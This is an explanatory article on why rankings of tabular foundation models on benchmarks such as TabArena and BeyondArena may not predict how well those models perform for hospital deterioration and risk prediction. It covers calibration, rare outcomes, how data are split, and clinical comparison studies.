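# Why strong tabular benchmark results may not carry over to hospital risk prediction

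## Hospital risk models and the data they use

A clinical risk model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a stated outcome within a stated time, such as death before discharge or transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient already has a condition, and prognostic models estimate whether an event will happen later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of such models, describes their main use as helping clinicians decide whether to order more tests, watch a patient more closely or start treatment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of the US hospitals that answered a national survey in 2024 had predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Around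 nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients' health would change or what risks they faced.

Most of these models read a table with one row per patient or per moment in a patient's stay. Researchers compare methods for such data on public benchmarks, which are collections of tables from many fields. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), for example, reports first place on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. A method with that record may still give unreliable risks on a ward, because a benchmark usually tests a model on rows from the same pool as the rows it learned from, and often on common outcomes. Patients on a ward come from a different place or a later year than those in the training data, the outcome may occur in only two or three in a hundred, and staff act on the size of the predicted risk as well as on how it ranks patients. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models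 Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), a comparison of methods on hospital records, describes the behaviour of recent benchmark leaders under clinical conditions as unclear.

### From a patient's record to a prediction

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 who came into hospital three days ago with pneumonia and is now on a general medical ward. At 14:00 a nurse enters a new set of vital signs. Software then gathers what the record holds at that moment into a single row of fixed length, part of which might look like this:

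| Column | Value at 14:00 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 71 | Admission record |
| Respiratory rate | 24 per minute | Nurse's entry at 14:00 |
| Highest respiratory rate in 24 hours | 28 per minute | Computed from earlier entries |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure in 24 hours | 98 mmHg | Computed from earlier entries |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 1.4 mg/dL | This morning's blood test |
| Lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply) | Missing | Nobody ordered the test |
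| Diagnosis code for heart failure | Yes | Earlier hospital stay |

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital ward model with 97 inputs, including age, vital signs and their trends, laboratory values, the time of day and nurses' assessments. When an input has no new measurement, eCARTv5 uses the most recent value. However, it treats lactate and blood gas results as missing after 24 hours, because they change fast and doctors tend to order these tests only for patients who are getting worse.

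A missing lactate result is itself informative. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that at one Korean hospital, over 80% of patients who stayed stable had no lactate result, compared with 7.37% of those who deteriorated. The team, several of whom work for the vendor of the model under study, also trained two experimental models. One used only age and five vital signs, and the other added a yes-or-no column for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results. Adding the column raised the AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.831 to 0.849. A model can therefore learn from doctors' suspicions as well as from the patient's condition. This signal lasts only while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, and *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) cautions that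 they may not, especially over long periods.

The prediction also needs a time and an outcome. eCARTv5 produces a new score whenever a new observation enters the record. In its live trial, the median was 74 observations per stay. Its outcome is a move from the ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours of the score. By 14:00 the next day, our patient's row will be labeled 1 if either event happened and 0 if neither did. The label depends partly on staff decisions. Churpek and colleagues could not separate expected transfers to intensive care from unforeseen ones, and two hospitals with different admission habits could label the same patient differently.

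If a hospital sets its alert threshold at 10%, a predicted risk of 8% triggers no alert, and the next score replaces it. At 10% or above, a nurse receives an alert, examines the patient and may call the rapid-response team, a group of clinicians who attend patients in sudden decline. At Kaiser Permanente, nurses at a remote site review the flagged records first. Kaiser Permanente (2020) reported that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert where the system was running, compared with 20.4% in the comparison group. These figures reflect the whole programme, including its nurses and procedures, so they do not show how much the model contributed.

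Developers fit and test a model on cohorts, which are groups of patients defined by place, period and entry rules. The eCARTv5 development cohort, for instance, consists of adults on the medical and surgical wards of seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022, and the team tested the finished model on patients from 21 hospitals in four other states. The cohorts differed in how common sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection) was. It was involved in 27% of the development admissions and 36% of those in the larger of the two test cohorts.

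### Three families of model

Logistic regression is the traditional choice for outcomes in the near future. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

The left side is the log-odds of the event. Suppose the constant $b_0$ is −4.0, which alone gives a risk of 1.8%, and our patient's breathing, blood pressure and age add 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The total is −2.4, a risk of about 8%. Anyone can check this sum by hand. However, an extra breath per minute adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the blood pressure, unless the developer adds a term that combines the two. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, was a logistic regression, as was eCARTv2, the predecessor of eCARTv5.

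Gradient-boosted trees use decision trees instead of fixed weights. Each tree splits patients into groups, perhaps first at a respiratory rate of 24 and then, within each group, at a systolic pressure of 100, and assigns each final group a small adjustment to the log-odds. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum over all the trees. Fast breathing can therefore count for more when blood pressure is low, without anyone specifying that combination in advance. The prediction changes in steps, so beyond the outermost split on a variable, a more extreme value has no further effect. The usual software packages are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Both eCARTv5 and the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model are gradient-boosted tree models.

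Tabular foundation models work differently. Developers pretrain a network once, on a very large number of tables, and it can then predict for a new table without retraining. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, set out the procedure for TabPFN, whose network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models:

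1. A program generates artificial tables. For each one it draws a random diagram of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and takes some points of the diagram as columns and another as the label. It adds flaws such as missing values. The team produced around 100 million tables this way.
2. In every table the program hides the labels of some rows. The network predicts them from the rows that still have labels, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. After this stage the weights stay fixed.
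3. The hospital supplies a table of past patients with their outcomes, along with the new patient's row, which has no outcome yet. These labelled patients are the context.
4. One pass through the network relates the new row to the labelled rows and returns a probability.

Steps 3 and 4 are in-context learning, in which the network predicts from labelled examples supplied as input, with no change to its weights. It approximates $p(y_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{new}}, X_{\text{context}}, y_{\text{context}})$, the probability of the new patient's outcome given her row and the labelled patients. The approximation is Bayesian, starting from the assumption that the hospital's table came from the same generator as the artificial tables and using the labelled patients to narrow down which kind of table it is.

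In its last stage, TabPFN-3 weights each labelled patient in its context by how closely that patient's internal representation matches the new patient's, then uses those weights to average the outcomes. If 8% of the weight falls on patients who deteriorated, the predicted risk is 8%, before any later adjustment. The fixed parameters of a network pretrained only on artificial tables contain no information about medicine or the hospital, so all of that information has to come from the labelled patients. If those patients were treated at another hospital, or in 2019, the information describes that hospital or that year. Prior Labs did include artificial tables in the pretraining where the rows to predict come later than the labelled rows or follow a different distribution, which may help with changes that resemble the artificial ones.

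Context also has a size limit. Hollmann and colleagues built their version of TabPFN for up to 10,000 rows, and Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on up to a million. The eCARTv5 development cohort has 901,491 admissions, which its developers split into eight-hour blocks with one row each, producing several million rows before any are dropped. A hospital system with data on this scale has to choose which past patients to supply as context. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists TabICL and Mitra among other models that, like TabPFN, learn from synthetic tables.

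### How rare the outcomes are

The event rate, or prevalence, is the share of patients or predictions for which the outcome occurs. It is low for the events that hospitals most want to foresee. Across the three eCARTv5 cohorts, 3.0% to 3.6% of admissions included a transfer from ward to intensive care, and 1.2% to 1.5% ended in death. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted sepsis in 3.3% of 227,091 hospital encounters, ranging from 2.2% to 7.1% across four health systems. Their figures include people seen only in the emergency department, which helps explain why the rate of death in hospital was as low as 0.4% at one site.

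These are rates per stay. The rate per prediction can be much lower, because a model such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which produces a score every 15 minutes, also scores the many uneventful hours before a patient falls ill.

Class imbalance, a large difference in number between patients with and without the outcome, affects both training and testing. Churpek and colleagues were concerned that trees can perform poorly on imbalanced data, so they discarded event-free rows from the training set until events made up half of it. A model trained on a half-and-half sample gives probabilities that are far too high for a real ward, and these must be converted back before staff can read them as risks.

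### Counting correct and incorrect alerts

Once a hospital sets a threshold, each patient falls into one of four cells of a confusion table. Here are invented counts for 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have the event:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 (true positives) | 96 (false positives) | 120 |
| No alert | 16 (false negatives) | 864 (true negatives) | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

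Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags (24 of 40, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag (864 of 960, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event (24 of 120, or 20%). Four out of five alerts that a nurse answers will therefore be for patients without the event, despite the model's 90% specificity. This is because the model wrongly flags 10% of the 960 patients without the event, and those 96 patients outnumber all 40 who have it.

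The invented counts are close to real ones. Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, and PPV from 13% to 26%.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

A model can rank patients correctly and still give every one of them the wrong risk. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Calibration is how well predicted risks agree with actual risks. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a risk of 20% have the event.

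Five patients are enough to show the difference. Patient C is the woman with pneumonia. For each patient, the third column gives the number of events among 100 patients just like them.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Events per 100 such patients | Doubled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2 | 4% |
| B | 4% | 4 | 8% |
| C | 8% | 8 | 16% |
| D | 15% | 15 | 30% |
| E | 30% | 30 | 60% |

Doubling every predicted risk keeps A to E in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The original model predicts 59 events among the 500 patients, which matches the number that occur, while the doubled model predicts 118. At an alert threshold of 10%, the original model flags D and E. The doubled model also flags C, although her real risk is still 8%. Raising the threshold to 20% would restore the original alerts, but the hospital would know to do this only if someone had compared the predictions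 with local outcomes and noticed the error.

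## What tabular benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A model's rank on a tabular benchmark summarizes thousands of separate tests in one number. The meaning of that number depends on five choices its builders made: which datasets to include, how to split each one into training and test rows, how much tuning to allow, which score to compute, and how to combine the scores. TabArena is a useful example because its team documented all five choices and many developers of tabular foundation models report their results on it.

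### How TabArena arrives at a ranking

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets in 13 earlier benchmarks. They removed duplicates, tables made from images and other non-tabular sources, tables that nobody had published for a real prediction task, and tables with quality or licence problems. They also required between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Thirty-eight of the 51 are classification tasks, and in the other 13 the target is a number.

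The most important condition for hospital use is that a dataset could enter only if a random split into training and test rows suited the original task. Such data is called independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every row is an independent draw from the same distribution. The team left data with time dependence, groups of subjects or distribution shifts for later versions. None of the eight datasets in TabReD, an earlier benchmark that splits data by time, passed the filter. Other benchmarks have the same restriction. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a newsletter post, describes TabBench V2, in which every dataset is IID and recent foundation models win about 83% of comparisons on accuracy.

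Benchmark tables also come with their columns already chosen. In the pneumonia example of the previous section, somebody had to decide to make the highest respiratory rate in 24 hours a column. TabArena includes no such work beyond what is already in each dataset, and Erickson and colleagues list this as a limitation that could change the ranking.

Because of the IID condition, the software splits each dataset at random into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, and rotates until every part has served as the test set. It repeats this procedure ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, so that a lucky split has little influence. If the rows were patients from several hospitals over ten years, the training data would include other patients from the same hospital and year for nearly every test patient.

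For most methods, the team tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, judged each by cross-validation within the training rows, and then also built an ensemble, which is a weighted average of models with different settings. At the benchmark's launch, CatBoost ranked first when each method could use only its single best setting. With ensembles, it was overtaken by LightGBM and by TabM and RealMLP, two neural networks trained from scratch on each table. A hospital that installs one LightGBM model with default settings therefore does not have the tuned ensemble that put LightGBM ahead of CatBoost on the leaderboard.

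TabArena uses the AUROC to score tasks with two outcomes, log-loss for tasks with three or more classes, and the typical size of the error for numerical targets. Log-loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the true class. Predicting death or deterioration is a task with two outcomes, so the AUROC applies, and doubling every predicted risk, as in the five-patient example, would not change a method's score on this leaderboard.

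### Elo ratings

An AUROC on one table and a numerical error on another have no common unit, so TabArena converts them into wins and losses. On each dataset, the method with the better score beats the other. The Elo system, which comes from chess, then assigns each method a rating $R$ such that the expected probability of method A beating method B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

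Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% expected chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the team fixed the scale by setting a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings at 1,000.

Elo ratings count a win the same whether the margin is large or tiny. Suppose that model A has an AUROC of 0.801 and model B has 0.800 on each of nine tables, but on a tenth A has 0.70 and B has 0.85. Model A wins nine times out of ten, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, even though B has the higher average AUROC (0.805 against 0.791) and A does badly on the tenth table. A win also doesn't show that a model is good enough to use. A model with an AUROC of 0.56 beats one with 0.55, but neither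 would help a nurse decide which patient to see first.

TabArena's leaderboard also reports improvability, which does take margins into account. It is the share of a method's error that switching to the best method for that dataset would remove. In October 2026, the average for a tuned LightGBM ensemble was 17%. If error is defined as 1 minus AUROC, a LightGBM model with an AUROC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20, and removing 17% of that error would raise the AUROC to about 0.83. This is a worthwhile gain, though smaller than a gap of several hundred Elo points might suggest, and it assumes knowing in advance which method will be best.

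### The same table can need different splits

Whether a random split is right depends on what the model is for. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) explain this with two people who have the same table of financial transactions. Alice wants to find past fraudulent transactions so investigators can follow up. Her unlabelled transactions come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, so a random split imitates her task, and a split by time would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop new fraudulent transactions as they happen. His model will be used only on transactions later than its training data, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row. With a random split, his model could learn from transactions made after those in the test set, and its score would be too high.

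This requires Alice's transactions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling rows between the training and test sets would not change their joint distribution. The transactions need not be independent of each other, and such tasks are conventionally called IID even when the rows are related.

The same distinction applies if the data are admissions to seven hospitals over ten years instead of transactions. A researcher who has experts check a random sample of the records for sepsis, then uses a model to find unrecorded cases in the rest, is in Alice's position and can use a random split. If the seven hospitals want to predict sepsis in next year's patients, they are in Bob's position. An eighth hospital considering the model needs a grouped split, which keeps all rows from one hospital on the same side so that the test hospitals are new to the model. But the eighth hospital will also use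 the model in a later year, and Purucker and colleagues point out that choosing one kind of split does not remove the other kind of structure from the data. Holding out whole hospitals, for example, still allows a model trained on rows from 2024 to be tested on rows from 2016.

Groups can also be smaller than a hospital, such as one patient's stay. If the eCARTv5 developers had split their eight-hour blocks at random, the 14:00 block of a stay could have been in the training set and the 22:00 block in the test set, with nearly the same values and often the same label. They avoided this by testing on other hospitals.

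### Results with temporal and grouped splits

BeyondArena, the benchmark Purucker and colleagues introduced in *Beyond IID*, includes all three kinds of task. They selected its 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates, including some from TabReD and from TableShift, a benchmark of distribution shifts. The datasets range from about a hundred training rows to a million. For temporal tasks, they chose a realistic period to predict, used all earlier data for training, and moved the dividing date back to create further tests. For grouped tasks, they did not split any group between training and test data.

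The main comparison covers 11 models. Three are tabular foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT), and the other eight include RealMLP, TabM, a linear model and the three usual boosted-tree packages. The team ran the foundation models without tuning but tried 25 random settings plus an ensemble for each of the others. The foundation models did best on IID data and on tables with up to 10,000 training rows. They were significantly better than every other method on half of all datasets, and at least one of them matched the best alternative on another fifth. They rarely came first on grouped, temporal and large datasets.

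Those three categories overlap, which makes the raw comparison hard to interpret. Of the temporal datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest, so a method that does poorly on large datasets can appear to do poorly on temporal data. Two of the foundation models did not run on the largest tables, and Purucker and colleagues filled the gaps with results from a default random forest. To separate the effects, they fitted a linear model that predicted the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from the dataset's task type, size, number of columns and column types. They added TabPFN-3, which can run on large tables. The only significant properties were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split. Foundation models were competitive on temporal data with fewer than 100,000 rows.

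This is encouraging for a hospital worried about next year's patients, but the evidence is weaker than it may look. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a newer foundation model, 103 of BeyondArena's 142 datasets have random splits. That leaves 39 for temporal and grouped tasks together, so a real effect of time could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The result also concerns only the ranking of methods, which would not change if every method lost the same amount of accuracy in later years.

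The finding on grouped data matters more for a model that has to work at a new hospital. Tuning may partly explain this finding. The team chose settings for the trees and neural networks by testing them on groups held out of the training data, so these methods could discard settings that worked only on familiar groups. The foundation models had no such step. Data preparation also contributed. In grouped tasks where each row has its own label, the team removed the column that identifies the group. TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when the team left the grouped data as it was, and they concluded that their results understate its performance.

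Newer models have narrowed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, September 2026) ranks the model first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned ensembles of neural networks still score highest on grouped, temporal and large data. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best older methods on grouped and temporal tasks. However, Prior Labs let its own models see the group identifier in some grouped tasks, which differs from the benchmark's usual procedure. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a still newer model ranks first on BeyondArena, ahead of TabPFN-3.5.

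### What a wrong split does to a ranking

Purucker and colleagues also tested the effect of using random splits on grouped data. They ran six methods on each of two of their grouped datasets, once with the correct grouped split and once with a random one.

The first dataset, *musk*, is an old chemistry benchmark for recognising molecules that smell of musk. A molecule can fold into several shapes, and each shape has its own row. With a random split, almost every method had an error near zero, probably because the training set included other shapes of the same molecules, with the same labels. A method could then succeed by recognising the molecule. The second dataset, *sat11_hand_algo_runtime*, concerns how long different programs take to solve a set of logic problems. Random splits made this task much easier too, though not trivial.

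In both cases the order of the methods changed as well as their scores. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, is 1 if every pair of methods keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. Between the grouped and random rankings, it was 0.60 for *musk* and 0.49 for the logic problems. If there are no ties, about one pair in five and one pair in four swapped, respectively. Someone choosing a method from the random-split results could therefore have picked the wrong one, as well as greatly overestimating its performance.

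Neither dataset is clinical, and two examples are too few to tell how large the distortion usually is. *Musk* may be an extreme case, because all rows for a molecule have the same label, whereas patients in one hospital have different outcomes. Its rows are more like repeated rows from one patient's stay than rows from different patients in the same hospital.

### The leaders in autumn 2026

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints both leaderboards from October 2026, with 99 entries on TabArena and 41 on BeyondArena. The table below shows three leading foundation models and the tuned ensembles of one neural network and of one boosted-tree package. Lower improvability is better. The two Elo columns have different zero points because BeyondArena sets default XGBoost at 1,000, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

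| Method | TabArena Elo | TabArena improvability | BeyondArena Elo | BeyondArena improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,429 | 7.8% |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 3.3% | 1,289 | 10.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6% | 1,377 | 11.0% |
| RealMLP (tuned ensemble) | 1,476 | 15.1% | 1,225 | 15.5% |
| LightGBM (tuned ensemble) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,150 | 17.4% |

Foundation models are clearly ahead of boosted trees on both leaderboards. Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 547 points on TabArena, for an expected win rate of 96%, and by 279 points on BeyondArena, for an expected win rate of 83%. The lead is smaller on BeyondArena, which includes grouped, temporal and very large tables.

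Differences among the leaders mean much less. Kumo-Tabular is nine Elo points ahead of LimiX-2 on TabArena, which corresponds to an expected win rate of only 51%, and its error bar extends about 100 points down and 160 up. LimiX-2 is ahead on improvability, which takes margins into account. LimiX-2 is much further behind on BeyondArena, but this may not be due to the type of task, because some entries there have stand-in results for datasets on which they did not run.

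The order at the top also changes quickly. In September, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods. By October it was fourth, and TabPFN-3, which the company had claimed was first earlier in the year, was twelfth. *Seldon TFM family* gives the latest standings, from November 2026. Its 109 entries include a new version of LimiX-2 at 1,998 points, Kumo-Tabular at 1,971 and Seldon, in fourth place, at 1,904. The 27-point gap between LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular means LimiX-2 is expected to win 54% of their comparisons. At this rate, the leader will change several times during a hospital project that takes a year to reach the wards.

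Many of the people who run these benchmarks also develop the methods in them. The TabArena team includes developers of TabPFN, TabICL, RealMLP and the software framework the benchmark runs on. Four members of the BeyondArena team are affiliated with Prior Labs, which sells access to TabPFN models. Both teams disclose these ties and publish their code, so others can repeat the tests. The central finding of *Beyond IID* is that foundation models fall behind on grouped and large data. This finding is easier to believe because it goes against Prior Labs' commercial interest. Reports in which a developer ranks its own new model, such as *TabPFN-3.5* and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, call for more caution.

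### What a random-split ranking is good for

TabArena carefully tests which method learns most from a table when the new rows come from the same pool, which is a narrower question than the one a hospital has. Repeated splits reduce the effect of chance. For seven of the 16 methods in the first version, the tuning ranges came from the methods' developers, so a weak result for one of these is unlikely to come from careless use. Erickson and colleagues state that the benchmark is restricted to IID data, and they warn that a single leaderboard number gives a limited view and can wrongly make lower-ranked methods seem unnecessary. In their tests, a combination of many methods beat every individual one.

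Some hospital work, such as searching old records for unrecorded sepsis, does fit the narrow question. For prediction at the bedside, the ranking can still help a team draw up a shortlist. Kumo-Tabular led both leaderboards in October, and foundation models were ahead of tuned trees on both, so the broad order carries over to a more varied set of tasks. It also holds to some extent for biomedical data. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) found that foundation models were the strongest family across 94 biomedical datasets, although trees and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive and the best choice depended on the type of data.

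A shortlist does not show how well any method on it will perform at a given hospital. A method can still rank first at a new site after its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.70, if its rivals' AUROCs fall as much.

### What the leaderboards do not report

Calibration is the most important omission for a model that predicts risk. Log-loss would reveal some calibration errors, but TabArena and BeyondArena use it only for tasks with three or more classes. When Purucker and colleagues added a calibration step to the finished predictions for those tasks, the ranking changed. Most methods improved, especially tree-based models, but TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP got worse. The test did not include binary tasks, the kind that hospitals have.

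Event counts are also hard to find. Beside each dataset's results, *Beyond IID* lists the number of rows and columns, the share of missing values and the year, but not how many rows have the outcome. For a rare outcome, that number matters more than the number of rows. If 1.2% of 10,000 admissions end in death, there are 120 deaths, and a test set containing a third of the data has about 40. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 40 events has a margin of error of about ±0.08, several times the usual difference between two good methods. Repeating the split makes the average steadier, but every split draws on the same 120 deaths.

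Grouped tasks come closest to testing a model at new hospitals, but the published results are averages over test sets, with a standard deviation. An average can hide poor performance at one hospital. For example, an average AUROC of 0.80 over five hospitals could mean 0.80 at each, or 0.85 at four and 0.60 at the fifth.

The rankings also don't account for how much harm each kind of error does. On a ward, a patient can die if a deterioration is missed, while a false alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and many false alerts reduce the staff's trust in the system. The AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a patient who has the event with one who does not, and it covers every possible alert threshold, including those that would flag half the ward. Two models with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different numbers of patients when limited to the few alerts per shift that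 nurses have time to answer.

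## How the benchmark leaders perform on hospital data

Foundation models lead the public leaderboards, but they have no comparable lead on patient data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 earlier clinical studies that compared TabPFN with other methods. TabPFN did best in seven, other methods did best in seven, and in the rest the best method depended on the task. One research group carried out 12 of the 21. The studies also differed in how they filled in missing values, encoded categories and tuned models, which may explain some of the differences in their results. Several recent comparisons apply one procedure to every method, but their results still differ on which is best.

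### TabPFN against boosted trees

Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN-2.5 and 12 other methods on 12 prediction tasks. Eight tasks use cancer registries in São Paulo and the United States, and the other four concern heart amyloidosis, inherited hearing loss, oesophageal cancer and metastatic disease. None of the tasks involves predicting whether patients will get worse during a hospital stay. The datasets have 788 to 139,528 patients, 15 to 1,877 columns and event rates from 2.5% to 72%. The team reduced any dataset with more than 100,000 rows to that size. For each task, they set aside 30% of the patients for testing, tried 50 random settings for each method, and then trained each one 100 times on resampled versions of the other 70%.

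TabPFN had a higher AUROC than the best competing model on two tasks and a lower one on ten, though most differences were within 0.02. The best competing model was LightGBM on six tasks, another boosted-tree model on four, and CatBoost and a random forest on one each. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best competing model, even though TabPFN ran on a GPU and the others ran on CPUs.

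TabPFN's losses on 10 of the 12 tasks make it look weaker than it was, because the team compared it on each task with the best of 12 rivals, chosen after seeing the test results. If all 13 methods were equally good, each would come first on only about one of the 12 tasks. The confidence intervals did not overlap on any task, but they reflect only the variation from resampling the training patients. The test patients stayed the same, and a different set could easily reverse a gap of 0.01.

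*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for TabPFN. The team compared ten models on eight datasets from one hospital in Jining, China. The datasets have 289 to 1,741 patients each, with event rates from 13% to 84%. The outcomes include kidney injury and blood clots in intensive care, and a second fracture in patients with osteoporosis. As in TabArena, the team tested on each random part of a dataset in turn, here using five parts and ten repeats.

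TabPFN had the highest AUROC on five of the eight datasets. CatBoost came first on two, and AutoGluon, which automatically tunes and combines many models, came first on one. TabPFN's largest lead over CatBoost was 0.036, on one of two re-fracture datasets, and they differed by at most 0.014 on the other seven datasets. Most of the other neural networks were unreliable. On one stroke dataset, TabNet had an AUROC of 0.350, which is worse than chance.

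The two studies therefore had different top performers, but on most tasks in both, the AUROCs of TabPFN and a well-tuned boosted-tree model differed by less than 0.02.

### A high AUROC with few cases found

TabPFN had its largest lead on the re-fracture dataset, in which about 230 of the 1,741 patients broke another bone. Its AUROC was 0.846, but at the threshold Wu and colleagues used, its sensitivity was 7.7% and its specificity 99.0%. Across the whole dataset, it would identify fewer than 20 of the patients who broke another bone and miss more than 200. None of the ten models had a sensitivity above 10%.

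The threshold is the likely cause. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the one that maximised Youden's index $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. TabPFN's reported figures give an index of 0.067, and this cannot be the maximum. If no threshold has an index above $J$, the whole ROC curve (sensitivity plotted against the false-positive rate) lies at or below a line $J$ above the diagonal, so

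$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + J - \tfrac{1}{2}J^2$$

If the maximum Youden index were 0.067, the AUROC could be at most 0.56. An AUROC of 0.846 requires a threshold with an index of about 0.45 or more, such as one with 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity.

The figures look more like the result of a fixed threshold of 50%, which few predicted risks exceed when only 13% of patients have the event. Results on the other datasets fit this explanation. Where 84% of patients had the outcome, TabPFN's sensitivity was 97% and its specificity only 43%. A hospital that used the re-fracture model with such a threshold would miss nearly all the patients it was meant to find, even though the model ranks patients well by risk.

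### Emergency, intensive-care and surgical patients

*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) used much larger datasets from acute care. MIMIC-IV-ED covers about 425,000 emergency department stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU covers about 200,000 intensive-care stays at many US hospitals. The study compared two foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICL, with XGBoost, random forests, single decision trees and TabNet on seven tasks, including predicting diagnosis, length of stay and destination after discharge. The foundation models had the best average ranks on the emergency data, but XGBoost ranked best on average on eICU.

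These rankings use macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a diagnosis with 20 patients counts as much as one with 20,000. F1 combines PPV and sensitivity. Scores generally fell as imbalance increased. Brima and Atemkeng varied the imbalance by changing the minimum number of patients a class needed to stay in the data. Lowering the minimum adds rare diagnoses, but it also gives the model more diagnoses to tell apart, which would make the task harder even if all were equally common. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about predicting a single rare event, such as death on the ward.

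*Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (2026) compares TabPFN with five conventional methods on six surgical tasks, using 67,134 patients from one medical centre and 6,888 from another. When more than 40% of patients had the outcome and the sample was large, TabPFN had the highest sensitivity and F1. When fewer than 20% had the outcome, TabPFN had the highest positive predictive value (PPV), but its predicted risks became noticeably less reliable. A high PPV is useful on a busy ward, but a model can achieve it by flagging only the most obvious cases, so it does not show that TabPFN found more of the patients at risk.

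### Why the studies disagree

Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. All the Jining datasets have fewer than 2,000 patients, and foundation models also do best on small tables in general-purpose benchmarks such as BeyondArena. Several of the registry tasks are far larger, which gives boosted trees more data to learn from.

A low event rate by itself does not put TabPFN at a disadvantage, since its largest lead in Jining was on the dataset with the lowest rate, which still had about 230 events. With fewer events, a comparison can become meaningless. The master's thesis *Validation of accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Tran, 2025) compared TabPFN with three tree-based methods on 992 patients with heart failure, 94 of whom died suddenly. TabPFN was significantly better in cross-validation, but on separate test patients the order of the methods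 reversed and all performed close to chance. If a fifth of the patients were in the test set, it would contain about 19 deaths, and an AUROC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.14.

The studies also differed in which models they compared with the foundation models and how they tuned them. LightGBM, which ranked first most often on the registry tasks, was not one of the ten models tested in Jining. Wu and colleagues limited CatBoost to 200 trees with a maximum depth of 6, while Shaktah and colleagues allowed 500 trees and a depth of 10. Brima and Atemkeng tuned XGBoost for 100 rounds but did not tune the foundation models. A hospital with nobody to tune models might consider that comparison either unfair to the foundation models or realistic, because one of their main attractions is that they work without tuning.

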